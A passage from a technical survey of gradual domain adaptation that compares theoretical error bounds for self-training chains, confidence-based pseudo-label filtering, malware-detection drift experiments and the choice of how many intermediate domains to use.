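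This bound compares teacher and student on the same data. In a gradual chain, each shift adds error before the student can remove any. The table uses κ = 6 and ν = 0.5 percent, and in its second row, each shift adds 5 percentage points to the teacher's error.

| | Start | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Step 5 | Settles at |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No shift | 10% | 5.2% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 2.2% | 2.1% | 2% |
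| Shift adds 5 points per step | 10% | 7.2% | 6.1% | 5.6% | 5.5% | 5.4% | 5.3% |

With the shift, the chain receives 25 points of new error over five steps and still ends with less than it started with.

It is hard to establish whether real data expand this well. Wei and colleagues prove that round Gaussian clouds do, even with a very small radius. In 100 dimensions, with clouds scaled so that two random examples lie about 1.4 apart, a radius of 0.05 gives an expansion factor of 1.5 for sets of up to half of a class. A radius of 0.15 gives a factor of 6 for sets of up to 16 percent of a class. Even a compact set in 100 dimensions has neighbours in every direction, whereas a block in a row of points has them only at its two ends.

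Nobody can check this assumption on a finite dataset, because two training images are almost never neighbours. Wei and colleagues therefore used an image generator, which can produce any number of images in between. For typical misclassified images, they searched everything the generator could produce and found close neighbours that the classifier classified correctly. The nearest images in a training set of 100,000 were much further away. This supports the assumption for images, but a few examples do not measure κ.

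### Groups that span two domains

Wei and colleagues still need a teacher that is mostly right on the new data. *A Theory of Label Propagation for Subpopulation Shift* (Cai, Gao and colleagues, 2021) drops this requirement. It divides each class into groups, each with one part in the source data and one in the target data. In the class of dogs, for instance, one group's source part might be poodles eating dog food and its target part Labradors eating meat. The two parts must be close enough that the group expands as a whole, and different groups must not touch.

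The teacher may then be wrong on the entire target. In every source group, it only has to choose the right class more often than any other class, by some margin γ. With two classes, a teacher that is right on 60 percent of each source group has a margin of 0.2. The student has to be consistent across both domains, and of all the classifiers consistent enough, it is the one that agrees most with the teacher on the source. If each group is equally common in both domains and κ is at least 2, then

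target error ≤ 24ν/γ

The teacher's error affects the bound only through γ. But the bound's constant is large, so with γ = 0.2, a ν of 0.1 percent guarantees only an error below 12 percent. The theorem also concerns the best consistent classifier, and Cai and colleagues do not analyse whether training finds it.

If the source and target parts do not touch, unlabelled data in between can connect them, and Cai and colleagues prove a similar bound for this case. This resembles gradual adaptation, except that the student could train on all the intermediate data at once. Each input must then have the same true label throughout, which rules out cases like the two clusters that swap places on a circle. A gradual chain can follow those clusters because it trains on one domain at a time.

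Cai and colleagues tested consistency on a 30-class image task in which the source and target contain different subclasses of each class. A model trained only on the source was 56.7 percent accurate on the target. The better of two methods that make source and target features look alike reached 64.0 percent. FixMatch, which trains a model to give a heavily distorted image the same label as a lightly distorted copy, reached 72.6 percent. All the models started from the features of another network, which had learned without labels to place similar images together. The result therefore shows that consistency helps when such features exist. The experiment also had only one adaptation step, so it does not show what happens to errors over a chain.

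### Knowing what the next domain can look like

Saberi and colleagues change the student in another way, by preparing it for the worst distribution that could come next from a known family 𝒢, which must contain every domain. The g(η) in their error recursion is what they call the compatibility function:

g(η) = max over P₀ in 𝒢 of [ min over M of ( max over P in 𝒢 within η of P₀ of M's error on P ) ]

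The innermost step takes the worst distribution within reach, the middle step chooses the classifier M that does best against it, and the outermost step assumes the worst starting distribution P₀.

At each step of the method, the current classifier labels the new domain and gets a share e of the labels wrong. Changing a point's label counts as a distance of λ, so the pseudo-labelled data lie at most λe from the true distribution. The next domain is at most η from that distribution, and so at most λe + η from the pseudo-labelled data. The method therefore trains against every member of the family within λe + η of the pseudo-labelled data. The value of e is unknown, so the method uses the worst-case error from the previous step, which is an upper limit on e. All these members lie within 2λe + η of the true distribution, so the next error in the recursion is at most g(2λe + η).

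Saberi and colleagues prove that the effect of early mistakes fades along the chain if g stays below α + η/(3λ) for every η, where α is a constant. The factor a is then 2/3, and the error never exceeds 3α + η/λ. With α = 1 percent, λ = 0.5 and η = 0.01, this bound is 5 percent after any number of steps.

For two round Gaussian clouds whose centres stay at least L from the midpoint, they prove that g is at most e^(−L²/(18σ²)) for any η up to L/3. This limit does not depend on η, so it holds for the whole chain. If g has to cover every possible distribution instead of only Gaussian clouds, it is larger and grows with the square root of η. The resulting bound contains the term η^(1/2^T), which is 0.87 for a shift of 0.01 after five steps, so making the steps smaller hardly improves the guarantee.

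However, the limit on error for the clouds is loose. At L = 2σ, where the best classifier is wrong on 2.3 percent of points, the limit is 80 percent. It falls to 0.12 percent at L = 11σ, but clouds that far apart practically never overlap. The version for finite data also needs this separation, and in 100 dimensions over ten steps, it takes about 2.3 million unlabelled examples per domain to guarantee an error below roughly 24 percent.

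The proof also does not rule out that all the labels have been reversed. Saberi and colleagues therefore require only that either the final classifier or its exact opposite meets the limit. One labelled example from the target then shows, with high probability, which of the two to use. Under Kumar and colleagues' theorem, the chain needs no such check because each student has to stay near its teacher.

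In a more general result, the family contains distributions that expand and are smooth enough that a gentle deformation can turn any member into any other. The final error is then of order α + η however long the chain is, where α is now the error that some classifier can achieve on each domain. Under a gentle deformation, nearby points move together. The doubling chain violates this condition because it repeatedly pulls one batch out of the main group and leaves the rest in place.

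Anyone using the method has to know the family, the largest shift per step, and how to weigh a changed label against a moved input. If the family is too small, it may not contain the real next domain, in which case the guarantee doesn't hold. If it is too large, the bound grows again.

The experiment also depends on knowing what kind of shift to expect. Saberi and colleagues rotated MNIST digits in four steps of 15 degrees, with 4,200 images per domain. In the last domain, their method was 8 percentage points more accurate than their own run of Kumar and colleagues' method. A second network generated the worst-case images using a tool that can rotate, stretch and move a picture, so it was well suited to the rotation being tested. It is unclear what could replace that tool for a less familiar shift, such as the changing fashions in Portraits.

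### Dropping a misleading feature

Self-training can sometimes remove a teacher's mistakes even when they all have the same cause. In *Self-training Avoids Using Spurious Features Under Domain Shift*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2020) study a spurious feature, which correlates with the label in the source data but is unrelated to it in the target data. In a labelled set of digits, for example, colour might nearly always match class, while the target digits have random colours. A classifier trained on the source then relies partly on colour and misreads target digits whose colour doesn't match their class.

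Chen and colleagues analyse linear classifiers that start from the source model and relabel the target data after every small update. Their loss, e^(−|score|), is high for points the classifier is unsure about and low for points it is confident about. Each score is the sum of a part from the real signal and a part from the spurious feature, which is noise in the target data.

To see what this noise does to the loss, suppose the spurious part is +1 or −1 with equal chance, and compare that with removing it:

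| Score from the real signal | Loss with the spurious part | Loss without it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.37 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.21 | 0.14 |
| 10 | 0.00007 | 0.00005 |

For a point with a clear signal, the noise adds more loss when it lowers the score than it removes when it raises the score, so dropping the feature reduces the loss. For a point with no signal, any noise makes the classifier look more confident, so keeping the feature reduces the loss. Points with a score of 2 must outnumber those with a score of 0 by about 9 to 1 before dropping the feature reduces the overall loss. Points with a score of 10 would have to outnumber them by about 26,000 to 1, because their loss is so close to zero that the noise hardly changes it.

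This explains the two failures that Chen and colleagues describe. If the source classifier does not use the real signal, self-training increases its reliance on the spurious feature. The same can happen to an accurate classifier if its confidence is extremely high on nearly all points but low on a small group. Their theorem excludes both cases by assuming that the real signal forms well-separated clusters without sharp gaps in confidence, and that the source classifier is decently accurate on the target and relies only slightly on the spurious feature. Under these assumptions, self-training drives the weight on that feature to zero.

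Their experiments with neural networks support the same conclusion, but also show that a small change in the source data can determine whether self-training helps or hurts. When 95 percent of the source digits had the colour of their class, self-training raised accuracy on randomly coloured target digits from 82 to 91 percent. When 97 percent did, self-training lowered accuracy from 72 to 67 percent, although the unlabelled target data were the same. In a third test, a model learned to recognize gender in celebrity photographs from source pictures in which hair colour matched gender perfectly. Self-training raised its accuracy from 81 to 88 percent, but here the model also kept training on the labelled source pictures.

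Even a successful run introduces some errors. In an easier, two-class version of the digit test, self-training corrected the predictions for 349 of 10,000 test digits but made 86 correct predictions wrong.

These were all single shifts. In a chain, correction can begin only once the spurious feature stops correlating with the label. If colour still matches the class in every intermediate domain, nothing in the data trains a student to stop using it.

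### Random error fades and signal is lost

*Why Self-Training Helps and Hurts* (Wu, Yang and Sun, 2026) shows that correction can also do harm, which builds up more slowly than the benefit. The paper studies linear regression, where the model predicts a number, in the case where there are more features than examples. The first model learns from noisy labels. Every later model learns from its predecessor's exact predictions on a fresh set of inputs. The method picks the model with the smallest weights among all those that fit these predictions perfectly.

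The student differs from its teacher even without hard labels, because it has fewer examples than features. The inputs therefore miss some directions, and the student sets its weights to zero in those directions. With at least as many examples as features, it would copy the teacher exactly. The shortage of data has the same role here as regularization in a classifier.

More of a weight survives each round when the inputs vary more widely in its direction. With twice as many features as examples, on average half of the weight survives each round along a typical direction, where the inputs have a variance of 1, and about 96 percent survives along a direction with a variance of 25. Random error from the noisy labels is spread over all directions, so it fades quickly. The true signal fades more slowly if it lies along the high-variance direction.

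The table applies their formulas to this case, with a true weight of 1 and a label noise variance of 4. A model that always predicted zero would have an error of 25.

| Rounds of self-training | Error from lost signal | Random error | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.04 | 4.04 | 4.07 |
| 1 | 0.14 | 2.05 | 2.19 |
| 2 | 0.31 | 1.06 | 1.37 |
| 3 | 0.53 | 0.56 | 1.09 |
| 4 | 0.79 | 0.31 | 1.10 |
| 5 | 1.10 | 0.18 | 1.28 |
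| 10 | 3.07 | 0.04 | 3.11 |
| 20 | 7.87 | 0.02 | 7.89 |

The total error falls at first and then rises with further rounds. Three rounds cut it by almost three quarters, but after 13 rounds the model is worse than if it had never been retrained. By then there is almost no random error left to remove, while each further round removes another 4 percent of the signal.

The error curve is U-shaped only if the signal is stronger than the noise around it. If the inputs vary equally in all directions, signal and noise fade at the same rate, and the error only rises or only falls. If it falls, it approaches the error of a model that always predicts zero. When there are several signals of different strengths, the weaker ones fade first. A model could therefore improve on average while losing what it had learned about rare or faint patterns.

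Wu and colleagues also give a rule for finding the round with the lowest error. It estimates the error after each round from the original noisy labels and the inputs used since, without a separate test set. Their general theory allows the spread of the inputs to vary from round to round but assumes that the true relation between inputs and labels stays fixed. The rule therefore does not directly apply to a gradual chain, where that relation may change.

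A neural network trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, showed the same curve. With moderate noise in the first labels, the test error fell and then rose again. With heavy noise, the improvement lasted longer, as the theory predicts. A classifier that learns from hard labels has some protection that the regression model lacks, because hardening restores a shrunken score to full strength unless the signal has become so weak that the score's sign has changed.

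### The same error rate with three outcomes

Whether a chain corrects an error depends less on how many labels are wrong than on where they are. Suppose the data form ten separate groups of equal size, each belonging to one of two classes. The student gives each group the single label that matches the most pseudo-labels in that group. The teacher is wrong on 12 percent of the data in all three rows.

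| Where the teacher's mistakes are | Student's error |
|---|---|
| 12 percent of every group | 0% |
| All of one group and 20 percent of another | 10% |
| 60 percent of each of two groups | 20% |

Scattered errors disappear in one step. A group that the teacher mislabels completely stays wrong, because no correct label within it contradicts the others. A group with mostly wrong labels gets worse. Further rounds change nothing in any row, because every group has a single label after the first step.

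"Scattered" here means that the wrong labels are spread among correctly labelled neighbours. The colour mistakes in Chen and colleagues' test are systematic in the usual sense, because they have a single cause. But the target digits have random colours, so most digits of any one shape are labelled correctly. When the digits were more strongly linked to colour in the source data, too many labels were wrong for self-training to correct them.

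Which points count as neighbours also depends on the student. In the doubling chain, the mislabelled positives sit at −1, two units from the main group of positives at 1 and nine units from the negatives. A student that only has to keep its margin leaves them mislabelled. A student that had to give the same label to everything within slightly more than one unit of each point could not put its threshold between −1 and 1. It would have to override the labels of either the 1 percent at −1 or the 49 percent at 1, so it would correct the smaller group at the first step, and the doubling would never begin. If the classes were less than two units apart, the same requirement would do harm by forcing them to share a label.

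Systematic errors are those that a whole neighbourhood shares. The chain can produce them itself, as it does when repeated regression loses signal. A few true labels will reveal these errors, but more unlabelled data will not, because a group whose labels are all wrong looks just as consistent as one whose labels are all right. Once a student has given each of the ten groups a single label, one true label per group is enough to find every remaining mistake.

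## Discarding or down-weighting doubtful labels

In selective acceptance, the current model labels every example in the new domain, and the student trains only on the labels that pass a confidence test. The method relies on confidence because a gradual chain has no true labels to check against. If low-confidence labels are wrong more often than the others, a student that trains without them should inherit fewer errors. But the discarded examples are the ones nearest the decision boundary, and they may be the best evidence that the boundary needs to move.

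### Dropping the least confident tenth

To choose the 10 percent of examples to drop at each step, Kumar and colleagues measure confidence as the highest probability that the network gives to any class. They also ran every method without this filter. Target accuracies in percent were:

| | Rotating MNIST, filtered | Rotating MNIST, unfiltered | Portraits, filtered | Portraits, unfiltered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
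| Source classifier | 31.9 | 30.5 | 75.3 | 76.2 |
| Self-training on the target only | 33.0 | 31.1 | 76.9 | 76.9 |
| Self-training on the pooled data | 38.0 | 32.6 | 78.9 | 77.1 |
| Gradual self-training | 87.9 | 80.3 | 83.8 | 81.7 |

The source classifier uses no pseudo-labels, so the differences in its row are chance variation between runs. The gradual chain's gain of 7.6 points on rotating MNIST is much larger than this variation. Its gain of 2.1 points on Portraits is less certain, because the two confidence intervals touch. Filtering can do little for self-training on the rotated target alone, because the source classifier mislabels about 68 percent of those images. Even if every dropped label were wrong, 65 percent of the remaining labels would still be wrong.

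Doubtful labels also have a disproportionate effect on training. *Introducing Intermediate Domains for Effective Self-Training during Test-Time*, a paper on models that adapt while in use, points out that uncertain predictions are mostly wrong and produce large gradients under the cross-entropy loss. If the model gives its own hard label a probability p, the gradient on that label's score has size 1 − p. A label at 55 percent therefore produces a gradient nine times as large as one at 95 percent. When a doubtful label is right, the larger gradient helps the boundary follow the data.

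### Coverage against error

The bound in *Confidence-Guided Self-Training for Gradual Domain Adaptation* has a term for each side of this tradeoff: the error among the accepted pseudo-labels, and a coverage penalty for the rejected inputs, from which the student learns nothing. It also has terms for the shift, the sample size and the regularization.

*CW-BASS v2* (2026), which concerns labelling every pixel of an image, writes a similar tradeoff as a formula for choosing the cut-off. Multiplied by the number of examples, it is

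cost = mistakes kept + λ · examples discarded

where λ is the cost of losing one example, measured in mistakes. Suppose that 80 of 1,000 pseudo-labels are wrong. Sorted into tenths from the least confident upwards, the labels include 40, 20, 10, 5, 3 and 2 mistakes, and none after that.

| Discarded | Mistakes kept | Error among kept labels | Cost if λ = 0.15 | Cost if λ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
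| 0% | 80 | 8.0% | 80 | 80 |
| 10% | 40 | 4.4% | 55 | 70 |
| 20% | 20 | 2.5% | 50 | 80 |
| 30% | 10 | 1.4% | 55 | 100 |
| 50% | 2 | 0.4% | 77 | 152 |

Discarding a tenth of the labels is worthwhile if the share of wrong labels in it is above λ. The best choice is therefore to discard 20 percent in one column and 10 percent in the other. If confidence were unrelated to correctness, each tenth would contain eight wrong labels, and discarding any tenth would only waste data.

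This calculation can't be done in a gradual chain, because counting the mistakes in each tenth requires true labels. *CW-BASS v2* estimates the mistakes from held-out data and sets a separate threshold for each class, with lower thresholds for rare classes. This did not improve the results, but the paper's teachers were large pretrained models, which may leave fewer mistakes for a filter to correct.

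### Quantile thresholds and logarithmic growth

The 10 percent rule is a quantile threshold. It drops a fixed share of labels, so the confidence cut-off varies from batch to batch. A fixed threshold instead accepts every label above a set confidence, such as 90 percent, however many there are. In *Source-Free Domain Adaptation for Question Answering with Masked Self-training* (2022), a threshold of 0.9 accepted more than 20 percent of the first pseudo-labels on one set of questions but fewer than 10 percent on another, which seemed to lie further from the source. The paper recommends lowering the threshold until about 40 percent pass. Along a chain of domains, a fixed threshold would need this adjustment repeatedly.

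*Confidence-Guided Self-Training for Gradual Domain Adaptation* offers what it calls the first theoretical justification for quantile thresholds. A quantile threshold directly sets the share of labels accepted, and a stricter one reduces the error among them. Oymak and Gulcu had already proved that rejecting low-confidence examples can help on Gaussian clouds, but only for data whose distribution doesn't shift.

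The newer bound requires some link between confidence and correctness. This can be calibration, where labels given with 90 percent confidence are right 90 percent of the time, or a Tsybakov-type condition, which limits how many points have a nearly even chance of belonging to either class. For example, such a condition might allow at most 1 percent of points to have a probability between 0.4 and 0.6 of belonging to a given class.

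Under conditions that the paper calls mild, both terms accumulate only logarithmically. A running total grows this way if step k adds about 1/k as much as the first step. If the first step adds 10 points, the total is 29 after ten steps and 52 after a hundred, compared with 100 and 1,000 at a constant rate. If the coverage penalty is proportional to the share of examples rejected, dropping 10 percent at every step makes the total penalty grow linearly, because each step adds the same amount. For logarithmic growth, the rejected share would have to fall along the chain while the accepted labels became cleaner, which is a demanding requirement when the data keep shifting at the same rate.

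### Discarding the points that move the boundary

In the example with two moving intervals, only the negatives inside the teacher's margin cause the student to move its threshold after the first shift. These negatives are also the quarter of the data with the lowest confidence, so a filter that discards low-confidence labels can remove them.

The table shows which thresholds give the student zero loss when its slope is limited to 1. The last column applies if the threshold moved as little as possible at step 1.

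| Labels the student trains on | Threshold after step 1 | Threshold after step 2 |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.5 | 1 |
| All but the least confident 10% | 0.3 to 0.5 | 0.8 to 1 |
| All but the least confident 25% | 0 to 0.5 | 0.5 to 1 |
| Only those with a score of at least 1 in size | 0 to 0.5 | No negatives left |

With the 10 percent rule, the threshold lags by at most 0.2. The lag does not grow at later steps, and the error stays at zero. When the filter drops 25 percent, the student can copy its teacher at step 1, but the next shift brings more negatives inside the margin than the filter can drop, so the threshold has to move.

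The last row uses a fixed threshold of 73 percent confidence. If the student copies its teacher at step 1, every negative is inside the margin at step 2, so the filter rejects the whole class and the next student trains only on positives. The quantile rule has the opposite weakness, because it still accepts 90 percent of the labels after a sudden large shift, even if most of them are wrong.

Filtering also misses confident mistakes. In the chain whose error keeps doubling, the mislabelled group at −1 is as far from the threshold as the correctly labelled positives at 1, so no confidence cut-off can separate them. *Calibrated Adaptive Teacher for Domain Adaptive Intelligent Fault Diagnosis* (2023) describes a related problem in adapting models that detect machine faults. The models' confidence is poorly calibrated in the target domain, so selecting labels by confidence lets errors build up.

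### Malware that changes every month

Malware detection is a demanding test of these ideas because malware writers change their programs to avoid detection. DroidEvolver, an earlier detector that trained on its own labels, collapsed suddenly when tested with realistic proportions of malware, a failure known as self-poisoning. *ADAPT* (Alam, Piplai and Rastogi, 2025) tested a more selective method on two Android datasets (Drebin and APIGraph), two Windows datasets (BODMAS and EMBER) and one dataset of PDF files.

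In the Android experiments, each model first trained on one labelled year. Its settings were tuned on the next six months, and it was tested on the remaining data, which covered 18 months for Drebin and five and a half years for APIGraph. The model labelled each new month's programs and retrained on the labels it accepted. It also kept the original labelled data, unlike a plain gradual chain.

The method has a separate threshold for each class, because malware drifts more than harmless software and the models are less confident about it. Each month, the threshold τ for a class moves towards μ, the model's average confidence in its predictions of that class:

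new τ = λ·μ + (1 − λ)·τ

Here λ sets how far the threshold moves. The best starting thresholds were 0.96 to 0.98 for harmless programs but 0.63 to 0.70 for malware.

The table gives results for XGBoost, a model built from decision trees. The F1 score combines the share of malware that the model detects with the share of its alarms that are correct, and a perfect score is 100.

| F1 score | Drebin | APIGraph | BODMAS | EMBER | PDF |
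|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never updated | 44.9 | 66.5 | 99.2 | 92.3 | 97.9 |
| Updated with selected pseudo-labels | 57.1 | 73.2 | 99.6 | 93.5 | 98.6 |
| Updated with true labels | 68.3 | 85.5 | 99.6 | 93.1 | 99.2 |

Pseudo-labels closed about half of the gap to true labels on Drebin and a third on APIGraph, the two datasets with serious drift. The gain came from more than filtering, because the method also trains on altered copies of programs and uses mixup, which blends two programs and their labels and is meant to correct overconfidence. Without these two additions, XGBoost was clearly overconfident on APIGraph.

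One experiment bears on the objection to filtering. For the first six test months of APIGraph, Alam and colleagues replaced the two moving thresholds with the single strict threshold for harmless programs. The neural network's F1 score fell from 85.2 to 81.2, and the share of malware it missed rose from 21.4 to 25.1 percent. A random forest lost 2.8 points and XGBoost only 0.3. They explain that the strict threshold kept drifted malware out of the retraining data. The fixed threshold in the interval example similarly rejected the negatives.

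However, the lower threshold for malware also accepts more harmless programs wrongly labelled as malware. On APIGraph this problem grew, especially after four years. XGBoost's false alarm rate over the whole test rose from 0.97 to 2.26 percent.

The doubtful examples that a filter should discard first are also the ones most worth paying someone to label. On Drebin, XGBoost scored 62.5 with true labels for 50 randomly chosen programs a month, and 81.3 with true labels for the 50 programs with the least confident predictions. Adding pseudo-labels for the other programs raised the second score only to 81.7.

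The original labelled data also mattered. Alam and colleagues retrained XGBoost on pseudo-labels alone, as a gradual chain does. On Drebin, it still beat the version without updates by 11.3 points over the first year. On APIGraph, it led by only 0.8 points over 18 months, and over longer periods its average fell to 61.2, below the 66.5 that the model without updates averaged over the full test. Selective acceptance therefore delayed the build-up of errors on APIGraph but did not prevent it.

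Filtering does not always help, even in the short run. *Source-Free Domain Adaptation for Multi-Label Image Classification* (2026) dropped doubtful labels individually, because an image can have a few wrong labels when most are right. This did no better than keeping all the labels. The experiment used single runs and one measure of confidence, so it is weak evidence against filtering in general.

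### Giving new labels less weight at first

A method can also keep doubtful examples but limit their influence. *Safe-Subspace Pseudo-Label Refinement for Source-Free Graph Domain Adaptation* (2026) splits the target error into three parts: how poorly the student fits the accepted labels, the mistakes in those labels, and the error on the uncertain examples. Discarding the uncertain examples does not address the error on them, so the method keeps them in training with a soft penalty and gives hard labels only to reliable examples.

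The dynamic weighting that Wang and colleagues introduced in 2025 applies to whole domains instead of single labels. Each update uses a batch from the old domain and one from the new domain, and minimizes

(1 − φ) · average loss on the old batch + φ · average loss on the new batch

The weight φ rises from 0 to 1 in equal steps before the chain moves on to the next pair of domains. The model relabels the data as it trains, so by the time the new domain has full weight, its labels come from a partly adapted model. But all labels from the same domain get the same weight, however confident the model is in them.

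The gains of up to 11.2 points mentioned earlier come from the paper's text, which does not match its results table. In the table, the method beat the second-best one by 10.1 points on rotating MNIST, 6.5 on colour-shift MNIST, 1.0 on Portraits and 0.7 on Cover Type. The text gives 4.3 for Cover Type.

To test the schedule itself, Wang and colleagues used only the source and target domains, with four weighting steps between them:

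| Weight on the new domain | Rotating MNIST | Portraits |
|---|---|---|
| Rises in equal steps | 88.1 ± 1.5 | 85.3 ± 0.1 |
| Random values in rising order | 85.7 ± 0.5 | 84.5 ± 0.1 |
| Random values in any order | 86.1 ± 0.4 | 84.1 ± 0.1 |
| Fixed at 0.5 | 84.1 ± 0.0 | 84.7 ± 0.3 |

The equal steps did best on both datasets, though by less than a point on Portraits. But with a single weighting step, the random values in rising order did better than the equal steps on rotating MNIST (86.4 against 85.0).

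The schedule matters even less when real intermediate data are available. With four intermediate domains, adding weighting steps raised accuracy by at most one percentage point on any of the four datasets. On rotating MNIST, accuracy rose from 96.9 to 97.6 percent. The second-best method scored 87.5 percent, so nearly all of the lead came from other parts of the procedure.

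## How many steps to take and along which path

A gradual chain can divide the shift into more or fewer steps. More steps make each shift smaller but add rounds of retraining. The two bounds imply very different numbers of steps. The multiplicative bound is usually the weaker guarantee, but it describes this tradeoff better.

### A best number of steps under the multiplicative bound

Suppose that R = 1 and every point has to move 2.5 units in total, as in the example of the two moving intervals. With T equal steps, Δ∞ is 2.5/T. The simplified bound that Kumar and colleagues state then multiplies the source loss and the sampling error by

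β^(T+1), where β = 2/(1 − 2.5/T)

| Steps | Shift per step | β | β^(T+1) | β^T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.25 | No guarantee | | |
| 3 | 0.83 | 12 | 20,700 | 1,730 |
| 4 | 0.63 | 5.3 | 4,300 | 809 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 4 | 4,100 | 1,020 |
| 6 | 0.42 | 3.4 | 5,600 | 1,620 |
| 10 | 0.25 | 2.7 | 48,500 | 18,200 |

Going from three steps to five lowers the bound, because the shift at each step shrinks and β falls from 12 to 4. After that, β can fall only a little further, since it never goes below 2, and each extra step multiplies the bound by another factor of β. The bound is therefore smallest at five steps, but even there it is below 100 percent only if the source loss and the sampling error add up to less than about 1 in 4,100.

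The last column uses the sharper version of the bound, for unlimited data and perfectly separable classes, and four steps are best in that case. Four steps also beat five in the simplified version if the steps share a fixed pool of unlabelled data and sampling error is the main problem, because each step gets fewer examples when there are five.

The best step size is more stable than the best number. If D is the total distance and x = RΔ∞ is the step as a share of the margin, the logarithm of β^T is

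RD · ln(2/(1 − x))/x

The bound is smallest when x is about five eighths, whatever the total distance. Each additional margin of distance then multiplies the bound by about 15. If the points had to move 5 units instead of 2.5, the best chain would have eight steps and a factor of about 650,000.

A chain can succeed with fewer steps than the bound requires. In the interval example, a single step fails, but two steps of 1.25 succeed, even though each is longer than the margin. After the first shift, a quarter of the negatives have crossed the threshold and get the wrong label. The other negatives lie right beside them and outnumber them, so the student's loss is lowest if it doesn't fit the mislabelled points and puts its threshold between 1 and 1.25. As long as that threshold is above 1, the second step works in the same way, and the final error is zero.

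### Why the additive bound favours a single step

Without constants and logarithms, the part of the additive bound that depends on the chain is

TΔ + T/√n + 1/√(nT)

If the total distance TΔ is fixed, the first term is the same for any number of steps. The other two add up to (T + 1/√T)/√n, which is smallest when

1 − 1/(2T^(3/2)) = 0, so T = (1/2)^(2/3) ≈ 0.63

The number of steps must be a whole number, so although the calculated optimum is 0.63, the best choice is one. That means adapting directly to the target, whatever the distance and however many examples there are.

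Wang and colleagues do the calculation slightly differently. They fix the largest permitted average step, Δmax, instead of the total distance, and find the minimum at

T = (1/(2(1 + Δmax√n)))^(2/3)

This is even smaller, at 0.2 steps with 2,000 examples per domain and Δmax = 0.1. Because so few steps may not reach the target, they recommend the larger of this number and L/Δmax, where L is the distance from source to target. If we ignore the hidden constants, the formula always gives less than one step, so the recommendation is L/Δmax whenever the target is more than one permitted step away. For a distance of 2.5 and steps of at most 0.5, that is five steps.

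So the recommended number of steps is the fewest that can cover the distance, and it doesn't depend on the tradeoff between the terms of the bound. Choosing T now means choosing Δmax, and the additive bound gives no reason to prefer one value of Δmax over another.

The hidden factors could change this result, but they don't make it more useful. If we replace the last term with the full logarithmic term for a three-layer network, set its constant to 1 and keep 2,000 examples per domain, the best T rises to about 130, where the bound is above 1,600 percent. Other constants would give other optima. The logarithmic term also comes from the online-learning argument, and the bound can be proved without that argument.

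The two bounds differ because the additive one is linear in the size of the shift. Splitting a step of 0.8 into two of 0.4 leaves the additive bound's total distance term at 0.8. In the multiplicative bound, the same split lowers the factor for wrong pseudo-labels, 1/(1 − RΔ∞), from 5 for the single step to 1.7 for each smaller step.

This also weakens one of Wang and colleagues' objections to the multiplicative bound, that it makes every additional domain harmful. That is true if each new domain lengthens the path by another step of the same size. But if the source and target are fixed, the bound first falls and then rises as domains are added, which is the pattern Wang and colleagues set out to explain.

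### Experiments with different numbers of steps

To test their prediction, Wang and colleagues ran gradual self-training with different values of T on rotating MNIST, colour-shift MNIST, Portraits and Cover Type. For each dataset they tried three values of n, the number of unlabelled examples per domain, and averaged 20 runs per setting. They used small three-layer networks with dropout and batch normalization. Their version of Portraits was harder than the usual one because its source pictures ended in 1930 and its target pictures came from 2010 to 2013.

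On all four datasets and for each value of n, the target error fell and then rose as T increased. The paper plots these results as curves but does not list the best values of T.

Some of the improvement may come from more data and more training instead of smaller shifts. Since n stayed the same along each curve, a chain with ten steps had five times as many unlabelled examples and rounds of training as a chain with two.

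He and colleagues report results that give a rough estimate of the best number of steps. They first varied the number of real intermediate domains from zero to four, which gives one to five steps. They then lengthened the chains by adding one to four artificial domains in each gap. The table shows target accuracy in percent. The chains with up to five steps use only real data, and the longer ones combine four real intermediate domains with artificial ones.

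| Steps | Rotating MNIST | Colour-shift MNIST | Portraits | Cover Type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.3 | 40.5 | 73.3 | 63.0 |
| 2 | 56.3 | 54.2 | 74.5 | 65.9 |
| 3 | 61.6 | 67.6 | 77.0 | 66.9 |
| 4 | 66.3 | 73.9 | 80.7 | 66.9 |
| 5 | 75.5 | 77.4 | 82.0 | 67.7 |
| 10 | 83.8 | 84.4 | 82.8 | 69.6 |
| 15 | 84.0 | 91.8 | 83.6 | 68.1 |
| 20 | 86.4 | 91.0 | 82.4 | 69.7 |
| 25 | 82.7 | 91.3 | 81.8 | 69.4 |

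The best results came at 15 or 20 steps. Only rotating MNIST has a fairly clear peak, with a drop of nearly 4 points between 20 and 25 steps. On Portraits, the decline after 15 steps is within the margin of error, and the other two curves are practically flat from 15 steps on. The artificial domains only approximate real ones, so the best number of steps might have been different with real data.

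Taking too few steps reduces accuracy much more than taking too many. On rotating MNIST, accuracy was 36 points lower with a single step than with 20, but only 4 points lower with 25. Kumar and colleagues' comparison of 21 and 42 rounds supports this, with the advantage that both chains used the same pool of images. The longer chain was no less accurate, even though the additive bound's sampling term, T/√n, is 2.8 times as large for it.

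Neither theory predicts these optima. The simple form of the additive bound favours one step, and L/Δmax can give any number of steps, depending on the step size permitted. The multiplicative bound has the right shape to explain why an optimum might exist, but the location of its minimum is hard to check because R is hard to determine for a neural network. Its sharper version has its minimum at 20 steps only if the data moves about 12.5 margins in total. The bound would then require a source loss below 1 in several hundred trillion, while the real chains worked with source errors of a few percent.

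To choose the number T in practice, He and colleagues suggest using the target examples with the most confident pseudo-labels as a validation set and picking the T that scores best on them. This can fail when a check matters most, because if the model that supplies the labels is confidently wrong about a whole group, chains that repeat the mistake score higher. He and colleagues consider this tuning generally unnecessary, since their method worked well with various numbers of artificial domains.

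### The shortest path between two domains

Under the additive bound, TΔ limits how much the loss can grow, so Wang and colleagues also recommend that anyone who can choose the intermediate domains make the path as short as possible. The shortest path is called a Wasserstein geodesic.

In terms of sand, take the plan that moves the first heap into the second at the lowest cost, and let every grain travel to its destination in a straight line at constant speed. At time t, between 0 and 1, a grain going from x to x′ has reached

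(1 − t)x + t·x′

The heaps that form along the way make up the geodesic. Its length is L, the direct distance from source to target, and no path can be shorter, just as a detour on a map is never shorter than the straight line. Between times s and t, each grain covers a share t − s of its journey, so the heaps at those times are (t − s)L apart. The shares of all the steps add up to 1, so their lengths add up to L.

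He et al. recommend spacing the intermediate domains evenly along the geodesic. Even spacing gives the minimum path length, but so does uneven spacing, because the steps' shares of the path add up to 1 either way.

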